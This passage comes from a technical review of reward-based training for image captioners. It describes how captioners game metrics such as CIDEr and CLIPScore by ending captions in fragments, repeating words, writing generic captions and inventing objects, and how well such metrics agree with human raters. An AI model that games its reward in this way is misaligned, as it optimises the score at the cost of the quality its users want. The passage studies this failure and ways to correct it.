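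Readers of a paper can easily miss the problem because half of the captions are still complete. Hu and colleagues checked the code of 25 captioning systems from 2018 to 2022. Twelve followed the standard version, eight left out the marker, and five had no available code. When they retrained AoANet, a leading captioner from 2019, without the marker, its CIDEr rose from 127.6 to 131.0, nearly matching the 131.8 that X-Transformer, a leading captioner from 2020, scored with the marker. Some of the apparent progress in those years could therefore come from sentence fragments. Hu and colleagues released a software library that generates a short code showing how training handled the marker, which papers can report. ExpansionNet v2, the starting model for the weight-averaging experiments in the previous section, includes the marker.

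Guo and colleagues instead let the captioner choose a word during training only if it completed a four-word sequence that occurred at least five times in the training captions. This cut the choice from more than 9,000 words to an average of 56 and eliminated the broken endings, presumably because people rarely end a caption with "with a". For a captioner with attention, this method had a CIDEr score of 102.0. Self-critical training scored 105.7 with the broken endings and 100.8 after they were removed.

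Ten volunteers compared captions from the restricted and unrestricted models for 200 images. They preferred the restricted model in 400 judgments and the unrestricted one in 251, and saw no real difference in 349. The restricted model also learned only from the best of ten sampled captions, which may explain some of its advantage.

In a second version, a small language model determined which words the captioner could use. This version reached a CIDEr of 105.9 without broken endings, so the fragments weren't necessary for a high score on these images. On the official COCO server, however, it scored 5 points lower than the unrestricted model, which produced broken endings in 72.7 percent of its captions there. Including the marker in the reward is simpler and doesn't restrict the captioner's vocabulary.

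### Repeating words to gain length

The length penalty in CIDEr-D can also encourage bad captions when the references are long. A caption 10 words shorter than its reference keeps only 25 percent of its credit, and one 20 words shorter keeps 0.4 percent. If a 10-word caption has a 20-word reference, adding four words raises the share it keeps from 25 to 61 percent. Even if the new words match nothing in the reference, this gain will often outweigh the drop in similarity.

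Captioners trained on CIDEr-D can learn to repeat words to make their captions longer. This rarely matters on COCO, where most references are short. *CIDEr-R* (2021) found that captioners tended to do it on #PraCegoVer, a dataset with only one reference per image and large differences in length. One Portuguese caption describes a woman holding "um livro com livros" ("a book with books"). The paper proposes a revised metric, also called CIDEr-R, and reports that training on it gave more descriptive captions.

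### Captions that fit many pictures

A caption can be correct but uninformative. *Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions* (Luo, Price and colleagues, 2018) shows a photograph of a jetliner taking off from a runway and another of a jet above the clouds. A CIDEr-trained captioner wrote "a large airplane is flying in the sky" for both. CIDEr favors the safer wording, as it favors "dog" over "dachshund", especially when only one reference writer mentioned the detail.

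To counter this, Luo and colleagues added a reward for captions that identify their image. They used a retrieval model, a network that gives a similarity $s(I, c)$ to any image $I$ and caption $c$. For each caption, they computed the loss

$$L(c, I) = \max_{c'}\big[\,0.2 + s(I, c') - s(I, c)\,\big]_+ + \max_{I'}\big[\,0.2 + s(I', c) - s(I, c)\,\big]_+,$$

where $c'$ and $I'$ are the other captions and images in a batch of 128, and $[x]_+$ is $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The loss is zero only if the caption and its image match each other better than any alternative by at least 0.2. Suppose the generic airplane caption has a similarity of 0.50 with its own image and 0.48 with another airplane picture. The second term is then 0.18. A caption that mentions the runway might have similarities of 0.55 and 0.30, which make that term zero.

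The reward was CIDEr minus $\lambda$ times this loss. For the evaluation, workers saw a caption with two similar images and chose the image it described. The last column shows how often at least four of five workers chose correctly, which would happen 19 percent of the time if they guessed. The column before it comes from a second retrieval model not used in training.

| Source of the captions | CIDEr | SPICE | Retrieval model correct | At least 4 of 5 workers correct |
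|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 122.0 | 21.3 | 66.9% | 59.1% |
| CIDEr | 126.0 | 22.6 | 65.1% | 56.0% |
| CIDEr, $\lambda = 1$ | 127.7 | 23.0 | 70.7% | 61.7% |
| CIDEr, $\lambda = 10$ | 114.3 | 22.0 | 79.1% | 64.6% |
| People | – | – | 74.1% | 82.4% |

CIDEr training raised CIDEr by 4 points but made the captions slightly less useful for telling images apart. With $\lambda = 1$, the captioner beat the CIDEr-trained one on every reported measure, so up to that point captions could become more specific without lowering CIDEr. With $\lambda = 10$, greater specificity came with a lower CIDEr.

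The last two rows show that a captioner can also game the new reward. The retrieval model was right more often with the captions from $\lambda = 10$ than with captions written by people, but the workers did much better with the human captions. The captioner had apparently learned cues that help a retrieval model more than they help people. Its captions also became less fluent, and one begins "a sunset of a sunset with a sunset".

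On the validation images, CIDEr training raised the SPICE score for claims about objects from 36.4 to 38.4 but lowered the score for colors from 11.8 to 7.2. Setting $\lambda = 10$ raised the color score to 12.9 and kept almost all of the gain on objects. The captioner also repeated itself less, writing 4,471 different captions for 5,000 images, compared with 2,640 after training on CIDEr alone.

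### Objects that aren't there

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) studied captions that mention objects missing from the image. For a photograph of a woman on the phone, one captioner wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", although there is no bench. This caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr and 0.22 on SPICE, while the correct caption "A woman is talking on a cell phone" scored 0.54 and 0.13.

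To measure the problem, Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR, which has two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}}.$$

CHAIR covers 80 types of object that COCO's annotators labeled in the images. A program finds mentions of these objects in the caption, including synonyms such as "player" for "person". It counts an object as invented if neither the labels nor any reference caption includes it. Both are necessary because reference writers leave out many objects and the labels use narrow categories such as "dining table".

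Rohrbach and colleagues compared five captioners before and after CIDEr training, always with beam search:

| Captioner | CIDEr | Captions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 → 93.0 | 17.7% → 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 → 103.9 | 15.4% → 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 → 106.7 | 10.8% → 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 → 117.2 | 8.4% → 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 → 120.6 | 8.3% → 10.4% |

After CIDEr training, the three captioners with attention invented objects more often, but the two without attention did not. TopDown's METEOR and SPICE scores rose along with its CIDEr score, so a results table with only the standard metrics would show improvement on every metric. Beam search contributes to the problem in at least one case, since the CIDEr-trained Att2In invented an object in 12.2 percent of its captions with beam search and 10.8 percent with greedy decoding.

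Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that CIDEr doesn't penalize invented objects enough. Suppose that ending a caption with "on a table" adds 20 points of CIDEr if the references mention a table and subtracts 10 if they don't. Guessing "on a table" raises the average score whenever the references mention a table for more than a third of similar pictures. A captioner that maximizes its average reward should make that guess every time, even though it will often be wrong.

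Their examples fit this account. Most of the captioners invented dining tables more often than any other object, typically after "sitting" or "on top of". Invented objects tended to come late in the sentence, on average at the sixth of nine words. The captioners that invented the most objects also made the kind of mistakes expected from a language model without access to the image.

Adversarial training had the opposite effect in the same study, reducing the share of captions with an invented object from 10.7 to 8.2 percent and lowering CIDEr from 100.4 to 79.3. Human raters had earlier judged the captions from both models about equally good, so the lower CIDEr did not reflect worse captions.

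Three years later, *Let there be a clock on the beach* (2021) again found that CIDEr training raised the standard scores and made several captioners invent more objects. To reduce these errors, the paper tested two captioners with the names of the objects in the image as additional input. This lowered CHAIR for both and raised the standard scores for one. Better information about the image can therefore reduce invented objects even when the reward stays the same.

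### Training on CLIP similarity

Reference captions leave out much of what is in an image, so a metric that compares the caption with the image itself might encourage more detail. Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, used CLIPScore as the reward in self-critical training. The last column of this table shows how often CLIP picked out the right image from the caption:

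| Reward | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | METEOR | CLIPScore | Right image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy) | 110.3 | 32.5 | 27.2 | 0.758 | 21.8% |
| CIDEr | 124.9 | 38.2 | 28.7 | 0.759 | 20.9% |
| CLIPScore | 11.2 | 6.2 | 18.7 | 0.860 | 42.5% |
| CIDEr + CLIPScore | 124.6 | 37.7 | 28.8 | 0.772 | 24.4% |
| CLIPScore + grammar | 71.0 | 16.9 | 24.9 | 0.793 | 35.8% |

Training on CIDEr barely changed CLIPScore. Training on CLIPScore doubled the share of correctly identified images, but CIDEr fell by 99 points. Some of this loss is harmless, because the captions contained correct details that no reference writer had mentioned. But many of the captions were badly written. One caption for a picture of an airport ended with "fog outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". CLIP wasn't trained to tell a sentence from a list of words, so it can give such a caption a high reward.

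CLIP found the right image 29.5 percent of the time with human reference captions and 42.5 percent of the time with captions from the CLIPScore-trained model. As in Luo's experiment, a machine did better with machine-written captions than with human ones. The comparison also favors the CLIPScore model, because CLIP provides both the reward and the test.

For the last row, Cho and colleagues taught CLIP's text network some grammar. They made bad captions by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words in the references, and trained a small additional network to estimate the probability $g(c)$ that a caption was grammatical. The new reward was

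$$r(c) = 2\,\text{CLIPScore}(c) + g(c).$$

This needs no reference captions during reward training. It raised CIDEr from 11.2 to 71.0, though CLIPScore fell from 0.860 to 0.793. The airport caption became "a lot of airplanes parked on a wet airport terminal", which mentions the wet weather that the CIDEr-trained model left out.

Adding CIDEr to CLIPScore also prevented the collapse. The resulting model was close to one trained on CIDEr alone, probably because CIDEr varies much more from caption to caption and so dominated the sum. Even so, the mixture raised image identification by 3.5 points and lowered CIDEr by only 0.3.

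Cho and colleagues then asked people to compare captions for 50 images, with ten judgments per image. People preferred the captions from CLIPScore with the grammar reward in 51.0 percent of judgments and those from CIDEr in 30.8 percent. The rest were ties. The gap was largest for descriptions of the background, at 53.9 to 25.4 percent. People also preferred the CLIPScore and grammar captions to those from the cross-entropy model overall, by 49.0 to 41.8 percent, but that difference could be due to chance.

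So a model with a CIDEr of 71 beat one with 125. But the test images came from Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images, and the captioners had trained on COCO. The CIDEr model might do better on images like those it trained on. The study also left out the models trained on plain CLIPScore and on the mixture with CIDEr, so it can't show how much people value the improvement in grammar, or whether they would have liked the mixture's captions just as much.

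### Keeping the captions fluent

Two papers from 2024 tried to train on CLIP-based metrics without losing fluency. In *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model*, Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues changed the reward, using a method they call Self-Cap. They first trained captioners on CLIPScore and on PAC-S, a similar metric whose CLIP model had extra training on cleaner captions. They then fine-tuned CLIP to give low scores to the flawed captions these captioners produced, whereas Cho had used randomly shuffled sentences as the bad captions. The fine-tuning used two flawed captions per image alongside the correct one. Finally, they used this new reward model to train another captioner with self-critical training.

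Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues kept the original metrics and changed the training method in *Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization*. Their method, DiCO, generates five captions for an image and lets the metric pick a winner $w$. The other four are the losers $l_1, \dots, l_4$. With $f$ for the captioner in training and $f_*$ for the original, the loss is $-\log\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ and

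$$x = \beta\left[\log\frac{f(w)}{f_*(w)} - \sum_{i=1}^{4}\gamma_i \log\frac{f(l_i)}{f_*(l_i)}\right].$$

The weights $\gamma_i$ add up to 1 and are larger for captions that score further below the winner. With the paper's settings, a losing caption that scores 0.01 lower than another gets about 20 times its weight.

Training makes the winner more probable and the losers less probable, but each update is multiplied by $1-\sigma(x)$. At the start, $f$ equals $f_*$, so $x$ is zero and this factor is 0.5. With $\beta = 0.2$, the factor falls to 0.12 when the bracket reaches 10 and to 0.02 when it reaches 20. Updates this small do little to move the captioner further from the original, a limit that self-critical training lacks.

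The two papers use the same image encoder and captioner design, so this table combines their results. The figure for repeated words is the average number per caption, and even a good caption repeats words like "a".

| Method and reward | CIDEr | CLIPScore | PAC-S | Repeated words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 112.4 | 0.755 | 0.830 | 1.5 |
| Self-critical, CIDEr | 129.0 | 0.757 | 0.833 | 1.4 |
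| Self-critical, CLIPScore | 1.1 | 0.851 | 0.846 | 11.2 |
| Self-critical, PAC-S | 40.7 | 0.810 | 0.870 | 5.1 |
| Self-Cap | 81.4 | 0.800 | 0.861 | 2.6 |
| DiCO, CLIPScore | 81.7 | 0.825 | 0.858 | 1.9 |
| DiCO, PAC-S | 84.8 | 0.814 | 0.882 | 1.9 |

Only 3.9 percent of the captions from self-critical training with CLIPScore as the reward passed an automatic grammar check, compared with 73.3 percent when the reward was PAC-S. With DiCO, the pass rates rose to 94.8 and 96.4 percent. For one picture, self-critical training on PAC-S produced "A rusted rusty rusty rusty rusty rusty rusty scissors in a garden", while DiCO produced an ordinary sentence about rusted scissors.

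With PAC-S as the reward, DiCO outperforms self-critical training across the metrics, so a high PAC-S did not require the repetition. With CLIPScore as the reward, DiCO reaches a lower CLIPScore than self-critical training but produces readable captions. DiCO with PAC-S also beats Self-Cap on every metric. But neither method removes the trade-off with CIDEr, since their captions still score more than 40 CIDEr points below those of the CIDEr-trained model.

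In a human comparison on COCO images, people considered DiCO's captions more helpful than those from self-critical training on PAC-S in 55.4 percent of cases and more correct in 59.4 percent, counting ties as half. They found DiCO's captions more helpful than those from Cho's plain CLIPScore model in 88.8 percent of cases. This fills part of the gap in Cho's study and suggests that people strongly dislike the captions from plain CLIPScore training. But the comparison doesn't include the same captioner trained on CIDEr, so it doesn't show that a CLIP-based reward works better than CIDEr on COCO.

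### More detail without a reward

Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva (2025), in *The Devil is in the EOS*, returned to the end-of-sentence marker for a different purpose. They argue that recent captioners write short captions because their training examples were short, so the models learned to stop early. Instead of rewarding detail, they trained three captioners simply to make the marker less probable. They also tried blocking the marker during decoding, with no training. These are the results for one captioner, PaliGemma, on images with detailed references:

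| | Words | CIDEr | CAPTURE | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.1 | 17.9 | 39.8 | 3.59 |
| Marker blocked | 32.8 | 11.9 | 43.1 | 1.89 |
| Marker less probable after training | 21.1 | 38.0 | 48.1 | 3.25 |

CAPTURE compares the objects, attributes and relations in the caption with those in the references, much as SPICE does. GPT-4 rated the captions' coherence from 1 to 5. Training more than doubled the captions' length and made them only slightly less coherent, but Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva report that invented objects also became more common.

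Blocking the marker also raised CAPTURE, but it made the text much less coherent. For another captioner, a version of BLIP-2, blocking gave the highest CAPTURE of the three methods (46.7, compared with 46.3 after training), but coherence was only 2.05. On a dataset whose references average 136 words, CIDEr was close to zero for every model. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva attribute this to the many phrases in long references that a caption fails to match. If they used CIDEr-D, its length penalty would be enough to explain the low scores.

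### Which second metric helps

Adding a second metric corrects a fault only if that metric scores the faulty caption lower. BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and METEOR, the metrics usually used alongside CIDEr, don't do this for captions that end in a fragment such as "with a". When Guo and colleagues removed these fragments from their attention captioner's output, BLEU-4 fell from 32.3 to 30.8, ROUGE-L from 53.8 to 53.1 and METEOR from 25.2 to 24.1. A weighted sum of these three metrics and CIDEr would therefore still reward the fragments. SPICE probably wouldn't reward them, since they name no object, but it wouldn't penalize them much either.

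Generic captions are easier to correct. Reference-based metrics depend on what the reference writers mentioned, while a retrieval score or CLIPScore can reward other details visible in the image. This is why a modest weight on Luo's retrieval loss helped, and why captions trained with Cho's mixture identified more images than those trained with CIDEr alone.

The choice of second metric matters a lot when it is meant to correct the bad grammar that comes from CLIPScore training. In the Self-Cap experiments, the model trained on CLIPScore had a CIDEr of 1.1, compared with 112.4 for cross-entropy, but its SPICE was still 18.5, compared with 20.5. CIDEr-D penalizes the extra length and broken phrases, while SPICE mostly does not. A mixture of CLIPScore and SPICE would probably also need a grammar reward or a limit on drift, because neither metric penalizes lists of words much.

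Invented objects are the hardest fault to correct with the standard metrics. Rohrbach and colleagues correlated each metric's scores for TopDown captions with the absence of invented objects, and found correlations of only 0.17 for METEOR, 0.19 for CIDEr and 0.22 for SPICE. CHAIR measures invented objects directly, but it covers only 80 types of object. A captioner could also get a perfect CHAIR score by naming no objects, so CHAIR would have to be combined with a metric that rewards mentioning what is there. CLIPScore might also help, since it detected most of the swapped nouns in Hessel's test, but Cho's main comparison of rewards doesn't include CHAIR or any other measure of invented objects.

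## Do better scores mean captions that people prefer?

On average, people rate captions with higher scores more highly, but the correlation is weak for the five usual metrics. It is weakest when comparing two reasonable captions for the same image, which reinforcement learning does constantly.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers collect human judgements in two main ways. Raters either grade each caption or see two captions and pick the better one. A metric agrees with the raters if it puts the captions in the same order. A common measure is Kendall's τ, which counts pairs of captions. A pair is concordant if the metric and the raters favor the same caption, and discordant if they favor different ones. With $n_c$ concordant and $n_d$ discordant pairs among $n$ captions, and no ties,

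$$\tau = \frac{n_c - n_d}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

The value is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose the dog picture from the earlier sections has no people in it. Raters give a 3 to caption A ("a dog on the beach"), a 2 to caption B, which mentions "some people", and a 4 to caption C ("a brown dog runs on the beach").

| | A | B | C | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
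| Raters | 3 | 2 | 4 | |
| BLEU-1 | 0.819 | 0.800 | 1.000 | 1 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.772 | 0.819 | 0.894 | 0.33 |
| METEOR | 0.636 | 0.799 | 0.793 | −0.33 |

Human grades often tie, so many studies use a version that corrects for this. *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (2025) defines it with $n_0$ for the number of all pairs, $n_1$ for pairs that tie on the metric and $n_2$ for pairs that tie in the ratings:

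$$\tau_b = \frac{n_c - n_d}{\sqrt{(n_0-n_1)(n_0-n_2)}}.$$

If the raters gave both A and C a 4, BLEU-1 would order the other two pairs correctly and get $2/\sqrt{3 \times 2} = 0.82$. Another version, $\tau_c$, adjusts for the number of grades on the scale.

Spearman's ρ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of ranks. In the table, it is 0.5 for ROUGE-L. Researchers often use it to compare rankings of whole captioning models. A metric can rank models well even if it ranks single captions badly, because random errors on single captions cancel out over thousands of images.

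### What the standard studies find

Berger and colleagues surveyed 314 papers and counted 71 automatic metrics. Most of the papers still rely on the usual five, although use of others has grown recently. Human evaluation has become less common. Every paper from 2010 to 2014 included it, but only 94 of the 314 did overall. Of those 94, only 19 reported statistical significance and 6 reported how well the raters agreed.

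They then tested the most common metrics on five sets of rated captions:

- Flickr8k-Expert has 5,822 captions written by people, though not always for the image shown. Hessel and colleagues describe the scale as running from 1, for a caption unrelated to the image, to 4, for one without any errors.
- Flickr8k-CF has 47,830 captions of the same kind. At least three crowd workers judged whether each one described the image.
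- Composite has human and machine captions, graded for correctness.
- Polaris has captions from ten models, graded on a five-point scale.
- THumB, from *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2021), has one human and four machine captions for each of 500 COCO images.

The table shows Kendall correlations for the first four sets and Pearson correlations for THumB, so the last column isn't comparable with the others.

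| Metric | Flickr8k-Expert | Flickr8k-CF | Composite | Polaris | THumB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.308 | 0.169 | 0.306 | 0.462 | 0.104 |
| ROUGE | 0.323 | 0.199 | 0.325 | 0.462 | 0.187 |
| METEOR | 0.418 | 0.223 | 0.390 | 0.512 | 0.185 |
| CIDEr | 0.439 | 0.246 | 0.375 | 0.521 | 0.224 |
| SPICE | 0.449 | 0.244 | 0.404 | 0.509 | 0.210 |
| Fitted sum of these five | 0.437 | 0.233 | 0.385 | 0.523 | 0.231 |
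| CLIPScore | 0.514 | 0.344 | 0.538 | 0.515 | 0.319 |
| RefCLIPScore | 0.530 | 0.364 | 0.554 | 0.541 | 0.407 |
| Polos | 0.564 | 0.378 | 0.580 | 0.578 | 0.434 |
| EnsembEval | 0.585 | 0.387 | 0.617 | 0.588 | 0.466 |

If there were no ties, CIDEr's correlation of 0.439 with human ratings on Flickr8k-Expert would mean that it orders 72 percent of caption pairs as the raters do, while random ordering would get 50 percent. CLIPScore does better than all five usual metrics on every set except Polaris. Polos, a network trained to predict human ratings, does better than CLIPScore.

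For the sixth row, Berger and colleagues chose the weights that best predicted the ratings in one part of Polaris. The resulting sum barely beats the best of the five metrics on two sets and loses to it on the other three. The five metrics apparently make many of the same mistakes, since all five fell into the same group when Berger and colleagues grouped 20 metrics by how closely their scores correlated.

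Their own metric, EnsembEval, combines nine metrics from different groups and has the highest correlation on every set. In one of their examples, a caption correctly mentions a blanket that no reference mentions. Polos, which uses the references, scores it low, while BLIP2Score, which compares the caption with the image, scores it high. The scores from the raters and EnsembEval are in between.

EnsembEval gives CIDEr a weight of −0.15 and ROUGE a weight of −0.07. Berger and colleagues say the negative weights correct for overlap between the metrics. This correction is harmless when the aim is to predict ratings. But if EnsembEval were used as a reward, a captioner could increase its reward by lowering its CIDEr score while its other scores stayed the same. Weights that predict the ratings of existing captions well can therefore be poor for training.

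### Two captions for the same image

The correlations above also count pairs of captions for different images, while self-critical training and GRPO only compare captions for the same image. Berger and colleagues tested this kind of comparison on two further datasets. In Pascal50S, 48 people judged which of two captions was more similar to a reference. In Reformulations, people corrected the errors in machine captions, and a metric should prefer the corrected version. The table shows how often each metric made the right choice:

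| Metric | One caption from another image | Human against machine | Both human | Both machine | Corrected against original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 92.3% | 85.6% | 59.8% | 57.3% | 49.8% |
| ROUGE | 95.2% | 91.9% | 63.1% | 60.3% | 53.1% |
| METEOR | 97.6% | 94.1% | 64.4% | 65.3% | 66.3% |
| CIDEr | 98.0% | 90.9% | 65.6% | 64.9% | 54.3% |
| SPICE | 94.3% | 85.5% | 61.2% | 49.5% | 67.6% |
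| CLIPScore | 99.3% | 96.3% | 56.1% | 71.2% | 80.8% |

All the metrics give a lower score to a caption that belongs to another image. When comparing two machine captions, CIDEr agrees with people's preference about two thirds of the time, and SPICE does no better than chance. BLEU-4 doesn't separate corrected captions from the originals, and CIDEr barely does. A correction may change only a word or two, and the references may not contain the new words.

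Pascal50S favors metrics that use references, because people compared the captions with a reference rather than with the image. The second column also looks better than it should for current purposes, because the dataset dates from 2015, when machine captions were much worse than human ones and therefore easy to recognize.

### Precision and recall rated separately

Kasai and colleagues rated stronger captioners. They graded each caption from 1 to 5 on precision (how accurate it is) and on recall (how much of the important content it covers). The total is the average of the two grades, minus small penalties for problems such as bad grammar or wordiness. The caption "there is something on something" gets a 5 for precision and a 1 for recall.

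Four of the paper's authors rated the captions without knowing which captioner had written each one. One graded each caption and another checked the grades. Their agreement (Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance) was 0.86 for precision and 0.82 for recall. It would probably have been lower if the second rater had graded independently instead of starting from the first one's grades.

| Source of the captions | Precision | Recall | Total | BLEU | ROUGE | SPICE | CIDEr | CLIPScore |
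|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.82 | 4.35 | 4.56 | 26.2 | 50.4 | 23.7 | 111.5 | 0.791 |
| VinVL-large | 4.54 | 3.97 | 4.25 | 33.3 | 56.5 | 26.4 | 141.8 | 0.784 |
| VinVL-base | 4.47 | 3.95 | 4.21 | 32.3 | 55.9 | 25.6 | 138.4 | 0.779 |
| Unified-VLP | 4.35 | 3.77 | 4.06 | 31.6 | 55.8 | 24.3 | 128.5 | 0.771 |
| Up-Down | 4.29 | 3.50 | 3.88 | 28.4 | 52.2 | 21.0 | 110.7 | 0.746 |

The metrics rank the four captioning models in the same order as the raters do, but most of the metrics rank human captions near the bottom. For CIDEr, Spearman's ρ is 1 for the models alone and falls to 0.4 when human captions are included. Five sources are too few for a precise figure, but the disagreement over human captions is large. CIDEr scores them 30 points below VinVL-large and level with Up-Down, the model whose captions the raters liked least. CLIPScore does rank human captions first, but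 only by 0.007.

One image shows a broken fire hydrant spraying water over a street and creating a rainbow. Two machine captions mention the hydrant and the water but not the rainbow, and score 139.2 and 205.2 on CIDEr. The human caption includes the rainbow and scores 120.5. The raters gave all three captions full marks for precision but gave the machine captions only a 3 for recall.

For single captions, CIDEr's correlation with the total grade is 0.33 among machine captions and 0.23 when human captions are included. With human captions included, CIDEr correlates more with precision (0.21) than with recall (0.11), while CLIPScore correlates more with recall (0.28) than with precision (0.17). The choice between the two metrics therefore depends partly on what the user needs. Kasai and colleagues suggest that captions for social media may need more recall. The total weights precision and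 recall equally, but they are graded separately, so users can weight them differently.

Fluency hardly affected the results, because nearly all the captions were fluent. The average penalty was 0.01, and no metric had a correlation with fluency above 0.1. Testing whether a metric penalizes bad grammar would require captions with more grammatical errors.

### Long captions from newer models

*CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared long captions from 14 vision-language models, which can answer questions about images as well as describe them. The images came from DOCCI, a dataset of photographs with long, careful human descriptions. The researchers first asked annotators to grade captions from 1 to 5, but the annotators agreed poorly because most captions covered the main content. So the researchers asked them to choose between two captions instead, and collected 6,522 choices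 between October 2024 and February 2025. They told annotators to penalize invented objects strictly and to ignore length unless a caption was noticeably too long.

To turn the choices into a ranking, they used the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each captioner $i$ a strength $s_i$ so that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,s_j - s_i}}.$$

A captioner whose strength is 1 point higher than another's should win 73 percent of their comparisons. GPT-4o ranked level with or above the human descriptions, while most open-source models ranked below them. The human lead in THumB therefore did not hold for long captions from the best models of 2024. Cheng and colleagues also found that expert annotators sometimes missed details that GPT-4o included.

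They then used each metric to pick the winner of every pair. The first column of numbers shows how often its picks matched the annotators', counting ties as a third possible answer. The second shows how well the ranking from those picks matched the human ranking.

| Judge | Same choice | Ranking of models (Spearman's ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| Another annotator | 0.683 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.628 | 0.930 |
| GPT-4o with a human reference | 0.627 | 0.943 |
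| Length (the longer caption wins) | 0.585 | 0.710 |
| METEOR | 0.576 | 0.785 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.474 | 0.424 |
| SPICE | 0.417 | 0.275 |
| CIDEr | 0.384 | −0.279 |
| CLIPScore | 0.325 | −0.574 |

CIDEr and CLIPScore tend to rank the models in the wrong order. A version of CLIPScore adapted for longer text still had a ρ of −0.226. Cheng and colleagues conclude that CLIP-style networks can't match the fine details of a long description to the image.

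METEOR agrees with the annotators' choices almost as often as GPT-4o does, but its ranking of the models is clearly worse because it is biased toward particular models. On average, METEOR's win rate for a model differed from the annotators' by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for GPT-4o. Testing on more images doesn't correct errors that always favor the same model. GPT-4o was also one of the 14 models, so it judged its own captions in some pairs.

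When the two captions came from models of similar strength, GPT-4o agreed with the annotators 55.7 percent of the time, and a second annotator agreed with them 62 percent of the time. Captions a model samples for the same image during training are probably at least as hard to tell apart.

### Why a metric that correlates can be a bad target

In CapArena, choosing the longer caption agrees with human preferences more often than any of the usual metrics does. Length predicts quality there because the extra words in the longer captions describe the image. Training only for length would remove that connection, because the captioner would add words whether or not they described the image.

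CLIPScore agrees with raters better than CIDEr does on four of the five sets of short captions, yet captioners trained on CLIPScore alone wrote strings of repeated words. As with SPICE, the correlation studies did not reveal this failure. Raters' preferences have also contradicted the scores in direct comparisons of trained captioners. Raters preferred captions from a captioner trained on SPIDEr to those from a higher-scoring one trained on a mixture of metrics, and captions from one trained on a CLIP-based reward to those from one trained on CIDEr.

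Part of the problem appears even without strange captions. Suppose a caption's score is $S = Q + E$, where $Q$ is its quality and $E$ is the metric's error. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, follow a normal distribution and are independent. For a caption that scores 3, the expected quality is

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S = 3] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(E)} \times 3 = \frac{1}{1+1}\times 3 = 1.5.$$

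The other half of the score is error. Choosing captions for their high scores also selects captions that the metric happens to overrate.

Averaging several metrics reduces the error, but only to the extent that their errors differ. If $K$ equally noisy metrics have errors with a pairwise correlation of $\rho$, their average has an error variance of $\rho + (1-\rho)/K$. For two metrics with independent errors, this variance is 0.5, and the expected quality of a caption with an average score of 3 rises to $3/1.5 = 2$. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance is 0.9, and the expected quality is only $3/1.9 = 1.58$.

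| Number of metrics | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.63 |
| Unlimited | 3.0 | 1.67 |

The table slightly overstates the benefit of averaging, because high averages are rarer than high single scores. About 1.7 percent of captions score at least 3 on one metric, but only 0.7 percent average at least 3 on two independent metrics. A caption at the cutoff for the top 1.7 percent has an expected quality of 1.73 when captions are ranked by the average of two independent metrics, and 1.54 when the two metrics are correlated.

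On THumB, the fitted sum of the five usual metrics reached a correlation of 0.231, compared with 0.224 for CIDEr alone. RefCLIPScore gained more by combining the image with the references, which differ more as sources of information than the five metrics do. Kasai and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.41 for RefCLIPScore, compared with 0.34 without its image part and 0.32 for CLIPScore.

The illustration still understates the risk of training on the metric. It assumes that a higher score always means higher expected quality, so raising the score may improve quality less than hoped but never lowers it. Quality can fall if the metric's errors are largest for bad captions. Suppose that one caption in 10,000 scores 10 because of a flaw in the metric, although its quality is −3. Over all captions, the correlation between score and quality drops only from 0.707 to 0.703. A study of 5,000 random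 captions has a 61 percent chance of including none of these flawed captions, but a captioner trained on the metric may well end up writing almost nothing else.

### Do averaged models come closer to what people want?

Rame and colleagues claim that averaging the weights of captioners trained on different metrics reduces reward misspecification, the gap between the proxy rewards and what the user wants. They argue for this with both theory and experiments.

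The theoretical part is a lemma. It assumes that the averaged models cover the whole Pareto front, and that the user's true reward is a weighted sum of the training metrics,

$$\hat{R} = \sum_i \hat{\mu}_i R_i, \qquad \hat{\mu}_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i \hat{\mu}_i = 1.$$

Then some averaged model $\sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i$ is the best possible one for $\hat{R}$. This follows because the best model for a weighted sum is on the front, and the averages cover the front. (If some weights are zero, another model may dominate the best one, but it has the same weighted sum and is just as good for the user.)

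The proof is sound, but both assumptions are doubtful for captions. Rame and colleagues' own experiments showed that the averages miss part of the front. The second assumption conflicts with THumB. VinVL-large scores higher than the human captions on BLEU, ROUGE, SPICE and CIDEr, so its weighted sum of these metrics is higher for any nonnegative weights, yet the raters preferred the human captions. Kasai and colleagues don't report METEOR, which Rame and colleagues also used, so preferences could still depend mostly on METEOR, but its correlation with the THumB ratings is only 0.185.

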